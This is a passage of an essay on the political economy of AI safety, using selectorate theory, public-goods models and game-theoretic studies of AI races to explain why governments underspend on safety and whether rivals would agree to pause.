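The model has no elections or coups. *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, an early paper on selectorate theory, also works out how long leaders last and how little they can spend while keeping their supporters loyal. The leader in the illustration spends the whole budget, which a secure autocrat would not do. This changes the result less than it may seem, because a leader who wants to keep money back will cut cash before safety. Up to W·B, a dollar of safety pleases supporters more than a dollar of cash does.

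Turnover matters more because safety programmes take time to produce benefits. Cash reaches supporters before the next election, whereas a safety programme may prevent a catastrophe years after the leader has left, if the successor keeps it. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* cites a 2023 American order that made companies building powerful AI share safety information with the government, a requirement that ended after a change of administration. If supporters think a programme has only an even chance of surviving long enough to be useful, they value it half as much as one that is certain to survive, and the leader spends half as much on it.

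The formula G = W·B also requires a large enough budget. If the larger democracy had only $4 billion, it would spend it all on safety, and the smaller one would add $2 billion to reach the $6 billion it wants. The smaller democracy free rides completely only if the larger one can afford to spend at least $6 billion.

Finally, the model assumes that every dollar buys some safety, but some projects are useless until they are finished. Suppose a global system for detecting engineered viruses costs $15 billion and is worth $120 to each person. The larger democracy would pay up to $12 billion and the smaller up to $7.2 billion, so neither will build it alone. If they agree to pay $10 billion and $5 billion, the smaller democracy now has a reason to pay, because both lose the whole system if either withdraws. But each may wait for the other, and then nothing gets built. In a footnote, Olson and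 Zeckhauser consider the similar possibility that a small country that could never defeat an invader alone might raise an army only as part of an alliance, where its soldiers could decide the outcome. They doubt that this matters much for defence, because even a small army can do enough damage to make an invasion not worthwhile.

### When the best or the weakest effort decides

In the model, only total spending counts. Other goods depend on the weakest or the best effort, a distinction that Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI and that goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) found that the shortfall tends to be considerably smaller when the weakest effort decides than when the total does, and larger when the best effort decides. The table below uses the two democracies to show why. Each row is a stable outcome, in which neither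 gains by changing its own spending, and the last column gives the level that would be best for their combined supporters.

| What determines the level of safety | Larger democracy spends | Smaller democracy spends | Level reached | Best level for both coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Best effort, if the larger pays | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $16 billion |
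| Best effort, if the smaller pays | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion |
| Weakest effort | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian's paper about keeping computer systems working, treats best effort as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the most to gain relative to its costs doing all the work. But with best effort, the smaller democracy can also be the one that pays. If it has spent $6 billion and only the total counts, the larger democracy will add $4 billion, because that costs each of its supporters $40 and brings safety worth $51. If only the best effort counts, the larger democracy can't add to the smaller one's project. It would have to spend the full $10 billion on a better project of its own, at $100 per supporter for the same $51, so it relies on the smaller democracy's $6 billion project instead.

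When global safety depends on the country that makes the weakest effort, free riding doesn't work, because a country that does less also lowers its own protection. Suppose the world consists of 80 identical democracies, each with 100 million residents who all belong to the winning coalition. If safety depends on total spending, together they spend $10 billion when they should spend $800 billion. If it depends on the weakest effort, each is willing to spend $10 billion as long as the others do, and $10 billion each is the best level for the world.

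Real countries differ, and the one least willing to spend limits everyone's safety. If one country's autocrat stops at $100 million, everything the others spend beyond $100 million each is wasted. A large coalition then doesn't help a democracy provide more safety by spending at home, but the democracy may still have a reason to pay for protection in the autocracy. If those two were the only countries that mattered, the democracy's leader would gain by paying to raise spending in both to $5 billion each, provided the autocrat let the money be spent as intended.

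Trust is also a problem. Each democracy will match the others whether they spend $6 billion, $1 billion or nothing, since none wants to spend more than the least careful country. Varian suggests that a legal standard of care can help by showing everyone which level to aim for. An agreed minimum standard could do the same for governments.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three versions in turn and reported that the results strongly confirmed the theory. They also noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their experiments tested individuals, so they don't show whether governments respond to the incentives in the same way.

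In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) is more hopeful about best-effort goods, which he says a single state or a few states can supply. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, takes up Barrett's example of defence against asteroids. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid costs $10 billion and is worth $1,000 to each person. A leader with 100 million supporters would pay for it alone, because they would gain $100 billion, and no second deflection would be needed. Hirshleifer's pessimism and Barrett's optimism are compatible because some projects have a natural end and others don't. Asteroid defence does, so free riding affects who pays for it more than whether anyone does. For work that could always go further, such as research, the country that pays stops when spending more is no longer worth the cost to its own supporters.

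### Where free riding affects AI safety least and most

Free riding affects the security of model weights least, because this is close to the weakest-effort case and a careless laboratory cannot rely on other laboratories' security. The main problem is a government or company that cares too little or cannot afford enough protection. Only those with dangerous models matter, so there are few weak points for now. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* warns that openly released weights already put significant potential for harm within anyone's reach, and that controls on computing power will stop working as developers need less of it. It proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. That would give a careless country's companies a private reason to improve, even if its leader placed no value on the safety of people abroad.

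The safety gained from testing models, tracking incidents and doing ordinary safety research depends mostly on total effort. The country with the largest stake is likely to pay for most of this work, and smaller democracies have good reason to rely on it. Each country that adopts rules for developers can also make the world somewhat safer, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. If they can do so easily, everyone's safety depends on the rules in the least strict country.

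Among goods that fit the three patterns, free riding is probably worst for research breakthroughs, because only the best result counts and it is unclear when the work is finished. Wulfsohn classes the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence, and expects that some government would make a substantial attempt at it if countries were not racing each other. Some government probably would try, but it seems likely to spend less than Wulfsohn expects. Nobody knows how much research would be enough, and a leader who counts only the benefits to domestic supporters will stop too early.

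*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, the outcome of an international meeting of scientists, says that some safety advances give competitors little edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The main difficulty with such work is paying for it rather than sharing the results.

Limits on AI development don't fit neatly into any of the three patterns. Barrett puts goods of this kind, such as bans on nuclear testing, in a separate category of mutual restraint. If one reckless project could cause a global catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least restrained country, as with stolen weights. But a country that breaks a limit also gains the forbidden system's capabilities, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that a country might sign an agreement and continue development in classified programmes.

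Harstad works out when a country would keep such a promise if others responded to cheating by abandoning the agreement. When members contribute the amount that is best for the group, each will comply if the chance of being caught is at least 1/δ − 1, where δ is the value it places on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. If it values next period's benefits at 90 percent of today's, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough. At 60 percent, the chance has to be 67 percent, and below 50 percent even certain detection won't deter it. A leader who expects to lose office soon may value the future that little. Harstad's condition also leaves out any gain from getting ahead of a rival, which would make cheating more attractive.

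## Why democratic leaders may put winning an AI race before shared safety

A country that leads in AI may become richer and better armed than its rivals, and its citizens share that advantage whether or not they voted for the government. Within the country, the lead is a public good, like national defence. Selectorate theory therefore implies that democratic leaders have a reason to race as well as a reason to guard against catastrophe.

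Suppose a government can speed up its country's AI development for $5 billion. The faster pace would bring each resident $200 worth of income and security but add a risk of catastrophe that each would pay $120 to avoid, leaving a net gain of $80 per resident. A leader who needs 100 million supporters would go ahead, because their combined gain of $8 billion exceeds the $5 billion cost. A leader who needs only 1 million supporters would give them the $5 billion in cash instead, because they would gain only $80 million in total from faster AI. Neither leader counts the loss to the 7.66 billion people abroad, which would be $153 billion even if the added risk cost them only $20 each.

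In this example, the large coalition makes the leader more eager for speed only because residents gain more from speed than they lose in safety. If residents would pay $220 to avoid the extra risk, neither leader would speed up, and the democratic leader would be more willing than the other to pay for caution. The argument that democracies race therefore depends on how much voters would gain from winning and how much they fear a catastrophe.

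### Why democratic leaders try hard to win wars

Selectorate theorists have developed the competitive side of the argument most fully for war. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) tried to explain eight known patterns in how democracies fight, including that they rarely fight each other. They argue that a leader with a large coalition stays in office through successful policy, and a lost war is a policy failure everyone can see, while an autocrat who loses a war may still be able to keep his generals loyal by paying them.

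Victory is a public good, so all of a leader's supporters benefit from it, whereas cash has to be divided among them. In the simplest case, extra resources, R, decide the outcome. The leader spends them on winning if v, the value of victory to each supporter, is greater than R/W, the cash each of the W supporters would otherwise receive. If victory is worth $500 to each supporter, a leader with 100 million supporters will spend up to $50 billion on winning, while one with 1 million will spend up to $500 million.

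Because a democracy will fight hard, other countries have reason not to attack it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that its leader also has reason to avoid risky wars, because a democratic leader is more likely than an autocrat to lose office after a defeat. They therefore expect democracies to start only wars they think they will win.

The four political scientists had built this account to fit patterns they already knew, so they could not use those patterns to test it. In 2004 they derived five new predictions and checked them against data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They compared how the odds of victory affected the willingness of leaders with large and small coalitions to enter wars and disputes short of war.

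Leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant than others to fight unless the odds were overwhelmingly in their favour. They were also more selective about lesser disputes, though less so than about wars. Leaders with small coalitions were not selective in this way about either. When a war dragged on, democracies tried harder than autocracies to win it, and they demobilised much more slowly afterwards. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries.

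Other research supports only parts of this account. *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* finds that democracies make a greater defence effort than other states in wartime, but carry lighter defence burdens and keep proportionately fewer soldiers in peacetime. Carter and Palmer (2016), in *How the Piper is Paid*, find that dictatorships cut their non-military spending more than democracies do when they go to war, and find little sign that democracies borrow more instead. This casts some doubt on the claim that democracies give up more to win, although a rich country may be able to fight hard without cutting much.

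Researchers also dispute the claim that defeat is especially dangerous for democratic leaders. Carter (2017), in *The Political Cost of War Mobilization in Democracies and Dictatorships*, notes recent research concluding that fighting or losing a war does no more political damage to democratic leaders than to dictators. Carter argues that mobilising for war should hurt democratic leaders more, because military spending rises while social spending often falls. Arena and Nicoletti add that the core assumptions of selectorate theory do not clearly predict peace between democracies. The evidence that democracies choose their wars carefully is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

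### From wars to an AI race

An AI race takes place in peacetime, when democracies usually spend less on defence than other states. Their wartime behaviour is a good guide to how they would act in an AI race only if voters come to see second place as a kind of defeat. Some American leaders already describe it that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a US government commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans). Such language suggests politicians expect voters to like winning, but it is weak evidence that voters would remove a leader who came second.

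Voters would also have to know who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that different parties will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. A leader whose country was behind might be able to hide it until after the next election. The same uncertainty would help an opponent accuse a cautious leader of falling behind.

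Democratic leaders who avoid wars they might lose may still enter an AI race with an uncertain outcome. A country can often stay out of a war by not starting one, but a country that stays out of an AI race may still lose if its rivals carry on. Rendall and colleagues warn that at most one party could win such a race and that it might not be the United States. A leader who is selective about conflicts would probably seek an agreement when her country's chances looked poor and race when they looked good.

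Racing can also do leaders much less political damage than going to war. A war may require a government to move money from hospitals to the army, and Carter expects democratic leaders to lose votes over that kind of cut. A government can speed up AI just by relaxing its rules and letting private companies pay for the development. Voters bear the extra risk, but they see no cut in services.

### Two reasons for going too fast

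A developer may go too fast because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others. This hazard externality resembles the neglect of foreigners that keeps safety spending low. The developer may also go too fast because arriving first wins a prize that would otherwise go to a rival, which is the contest incentive.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much each contributes in a model of three competing laboratories. He builds on older models of patent races and on a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which he credits with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

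The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time to produce results before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. If they avoid one, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the odds of beating that rival to it.

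A laboratory should accept another month of delay if the safety gain outweighs the cost of waiting. Gan measures the safety gain as the reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period. Waiting costs 0.25 percent a month because later profits are worth less. Under a rule that set one pace for all laboratories, they would keep slowing down until another month of delay reduced the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percent.

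A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 0.75 percent. The chance of beating its rivals adds another 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. In symbols, the threshold is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half.

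The table shows what happens with both reasons for speed, with only one of them, and with neither. (The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 percent share.)

| Reasons for speed in the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard externality and contest incentive | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
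| Contest incentive only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that reduction that comes from ending the contest depends on which of two causes of the risk is removed first. Removing the contest incentive first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. If the laboratories first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

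If governments behaved like these laboratories, persuading them to count harm abroad would help a lot but would not be enough. A government that gave full weight to the danger to foreigners but still wanted its own country to win would be in the second row of the table, where the risk is more than five times as high as under a common rule.

Spending more on safety doesn't end the race either. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. A democracy could therefore fund safety research generously and still create a lot of danger by racing. Gan also expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it audits safety but leaves companies free to choose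 their speed.

The percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the contest incentive at the strength that makes this their best choice. The contest incentive therefore includes any other motive for speed, such as revenue from customers during takeoff or a belief that the danger is small.

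Gan also tries a risk of 25 percent at full speed. Ending the contest then accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it comes first and 20 percent if it comes second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger problem. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest incentive can explain the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The model gives good reason to think that the two motives reinforce each other, but it does not measure the share due to either one.

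### When a foreign rival keeps going

If one of the three laboratories alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. A government that restrains its own industry faces a similar problem if a rival country does not slow down.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less and less to learn from the leader. If the leader instead cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that would be best without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months.

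The smallest steady research share that keeps the leader ahead is 0.85 percent. At that share, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 72 percent, compared with 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. The leader does better at 2.5 percent, where the risk is 57 percent, and better still by spending 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety, which lowers the risk to 41 percent.

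Some safety rules can increase the worldwide risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that researchers may use only AI models from some months earlier. These lower the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively, so a government that looked only at its own laboratories would conclude that the rules had worked. But with the follower racing, they raise the worldwide chance from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up with systems that are just as capable but less safe.

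The leading country still doesn't have to race. If it stops capability research for 12 months while continuing safety research, the worldwide risk falls from 80 to 29 percent, even though the follower keeps going. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 percent. In this model, the possibility of being overtaken limits how long a country can safely pause alone, but it is a poor reason not to pause at all.

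These results assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect the world. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk, but the risk is 79 percent if the follower's systems remain dangerous until it also completes takeoff.

Gan then asks when two rivals would keep an agreement to pause. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the country it deceives gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each would cheat, although both prefer a joint pause to a race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time would be enough to deter cheating, because the other country would respond by racing again.

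The agreement gets harder to keep over time because both countries continue to accumulate computing power, which would let a secret programme catch up faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so monitoring has to be more intensive and costs more. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to it. Closer rivals have less time to react, since a follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months.

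A country's temptation to cheat also depends on how much it values control. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and sole strategic control an additional value of 4, and says that no evidence guides either number. If control were worth less than 2, with his other inputs unchanged, neither country would gain by cheating on a pause that the other kept, even without monitoring. Whether democracies are more likely to race than autocracies therefore depends partly on whether their leaders value control more, relative to survival, than autocrats do.

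### Whether rulers with small coalitions want to win less

Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker, with no voters or generals, so his model cannot show whether democratic leaders would put winning an AI race before shared safety. Selectorate theory gives reasons to think they would and reasons to think they wouldn't, depending largely on who receives the gains from winning.

If winning an AI race mainly brings national security or prestige, the prize is a public good, and a ruler with a small coalition has less reason to pay for it than a democratic leader does. Such a ruler may also stay in power after coming second, as long as he can still pay his supporters.

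If a ruler can keep the prize for himself and his supporters, racing is more tempting when his coalition is small. Suppose winning brings in $100 billion but adds a risk that each person would pay $2,000 to avoid. Split equally among the 340 million residents of a democracy, the money comes to about $294 each. Even if only the leader's 100 million supporters shared it, each would get $1,000, so they would oppose the race. An autocrat with 1 million supporters could give each of them $100,000, and they would accept the risk. He might also use the AI to watch his opponents and make himself harder to overthrow.

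*A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008) similarly argues that the value of conquered territory depends on who will set its taxes. A dictator can keep the revenue, while the citizens of a democracy gain much less if they extend their own rights to the people they conquer. Two democracies that would extend these rights therefore have little economic reason to conquer each other. An AI race between them might likewise be less intense if each expected the winner to share the benefits.

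Fear of losing power may also make an autocrat compete harder. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions when a dispute's outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. A defeated president can usually retire, but a deposed dictator may face prison or death. If coming second in AI threatened his rule, he would have a strong reason to reject a compromise, but if he could easily survive it, he might find compromise easier than an elected leader would. Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts war involvement among different types of non-democracy, so we shouldn't expect all autocrats to behave alike.

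Evidence on war and defence somewhat supports the view that autocracies would race at least as readily as democracies. Autocracies carry heavier defence burdens in peacetime, and the 2004 study found that leaders with small coalitions did not become more cautious when their chances of winning were poor. Such a ruler might race even when behind, in a position where a democratic leader would prefer a deal.

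In the present rivalry, Rendall and colleagues judge that China, the autocracy, does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while American leaders talk openly about winning. This fits the idea that a national victory appeals most to leaders who need many supporters. But the United States is also ahead, and leaders who avoid contests they may lose have the most reason to compete when they expect to win. To separate the effects of coalition size and of being ahead, researchers would also need to see how a democracy behaves when it is behind and an autocracy when it is ahead.

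## The case that democracies' own stakes are large enough

For a large, rich democracy, protecting its own citizens from an AI catastrophe may be worth trillions of dollars. If so, its leader has good reason to pay for safety even if they don't care about foreigners.

### What a safer world is worth to Americans alone

US agencies value safety by estimating how much people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $14.2 million is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

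Suppose a programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, it would prevent 340,000 deaths on average, which is worth about $4.8 trillion at the official figure of roughly $14 million per death prevented. A leader who counted only 100 million supporters would still put the benefit at $1.4 trillion.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do a more cautious version of this calculation. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including better laboratory safety, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

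Such a catastrophe might spare some people, so Shulman and Thornley put each American's chance of dying in it at 5 in 9. The package would then save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, so the total benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and that the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounted by 7 percent a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the result doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

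Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits of that reduction are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much the package would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it. The argument for AI spending needs a much smaller effect, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

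The leader's decision also depends on whose benefits she counts. If she could instead give the $400 billion to 100 million supporters, she would compare it with their share of the $646 billion, about $196 billion, and refuse the package. With the 0.5-point estimate, their share would be nearly $1 trillion, and she would buy it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a country should spend on AI risk alone. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

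In Jones's model, people face a single danger after ten years, and until then they can give up some of their income to reduce the risk. In his main case the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

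| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations, and the model does not include people in other countries.

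### Why spending is so much lower

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. They cite an estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide in 2020, and spending has probably grown since. But roughly two thirds of Jones's simulations support spending at least $290 billion a year. Even $10 billion a year would be only about a thirtieth of that.

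A gap this wide suggests that indifference to foreigners is not the main reason spending is so low. In the earlier model of national provision, free riding affects who pays, but the world total never falls below what the country with the largest stake would buy for itself. If the total is far below what Americans' own lives would justify, something is stopping the American government from acting on its citizens' behalf.

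Suppose a government spends $1 billion on safety when $100 billion would be best for its own citizens and $1 trillion would be best for the world. If it did what was best for its citizens, it would spend 100 times as much. If it instead counted foreigners' interests but neglected everyone's safety to the same degree as it does now, it would spend only ten times as much. A government that did what was best for its own citizens would still spend $900 billion less than the world needs. Domestic failure may explain why spending is so low now, but indifference to foreigners would still matter after that failure was fixed.

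One likely cause of underspending is that voters and leaders don't believe the risk is large. In Jones's model, spending on safety is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by people's willingness to pay is greater than 1. In his main case, where the risk is 1 percent, the product is about 3 and a selfish voter should want to spend 15.8 percent of GDP. Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so the product falls to 1 when the risk is about a third of 1 percent. An equally selfish voter who puts the risk below that, at 0.1 percent for example, should want to spend nothing.

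Even voters who accept that the risk is real may do little about it. Shulman and Thornley point out that someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. This is free riding among citizens of the same country, and it leaves politicians with little reason to take up the cause. They hope that people willing to make sacrifices for others will publicise the danger until it becomes a political issue.

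Elections also favour benefits that arrive soon. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, the government pays today for a benefit ten years, or two and a half presidential terms, away. The package passes a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 7 percent but fails above about 12 percent, and a leader who thinks mainly about the next election might discount the future at a much higher rate. If the package reduced risk by 0.5 percentage points and each life were valued at $11.8 million, it would pass at rates up to about 39 percent. Short horizons matter less if the danger is close, but voters still can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen, so they may not reward the leader who prevented it.

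Some well-informed voters might also accept a large risk in exchange for AI's potential benefits. In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. People who get relatively little from extra consumption would accept a risk of 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even they would accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they care about their total chance of dying, not the cause. This weakens the argument that self-interested voters would want to slow AI down, but it is not a reason to spend less on making AI safe, since safer AI could provide the same cures.

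### Catastrophes that mostly strike other countries

Shulman and Thornley assume that a global catastrophe would be as likely to kill an American as anyone else. Suppose instead that an AI disaster would kill 100 million people, of whom 1 million would be American. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an average of 99,000 deaths abroad and 1,000 American deaths, the latter worth $14.2 billion at the official figure of $14.2 million per American life. If this cost $50 billion, a US government that counted only its own citizens would refuse to pay. But the spending would be worthwhile to anyone who also valued each foreign life at at least about $360,000, roughly a fortieth of the American figure.

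However, many disasters abroad would also harm people at home. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, Americans should be willing to pay up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. A nuclear war between other countries could also cause crops to fail in the United States, although researchers disagree about how severe the failures would be.

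Even for dangers that threaten everyone equally, one country's stake is not large enough to justify every worthwhile measure. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

### When self-interest is enough to stop a race

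*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether two selfish states might pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses to make its systems as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1 because extinction may be much worse than victory is good. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

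If the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. At one of the levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 percent. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When C is above about 1.6, this is less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9, because a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning.

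Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds", which differ in what the two states end up doing. (The values of C in the table come from applying their formulas.)

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal rivals, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, C above 8.9 |
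| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Leader with a 95 percent chance of winning an even race, C below 3.9 |

In the last example, the leader still has an 82 percent chance of winning after it pauses, so it has little reason to take a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If C is above 3.9, the follower pauses too. A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of victory, the two thresholds for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

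Disbelief in the risk has the opposite effect. If a leader thought racing brought only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe but the same improvement in the odds, C would have to be above 6.8 before she matched a rival's pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing and cite opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that many people take the danger seriously, but it does not show how bad leaders think it is compared with losing the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

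Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a ruling party may make choices that help it win the next election but harm the country later. In their model, an autocrat has the same kind of reason to pause as a democratic leader, since he would die in the catastrophe too.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival, profit-seeking firms that respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

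Suppose that a month of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. When both firms race, their profits grow by 1 percent a month, and when both pace themselves, by 0.5 percent. Pacing therefore costs each firm 0.5 percent a month in growth. If racing adds a monthly risk of disaster below 0.5 percent, both firms race. (When the risk rises during the race, the relevant figure is the constant risk that would reduce expected profits by the same amount.)

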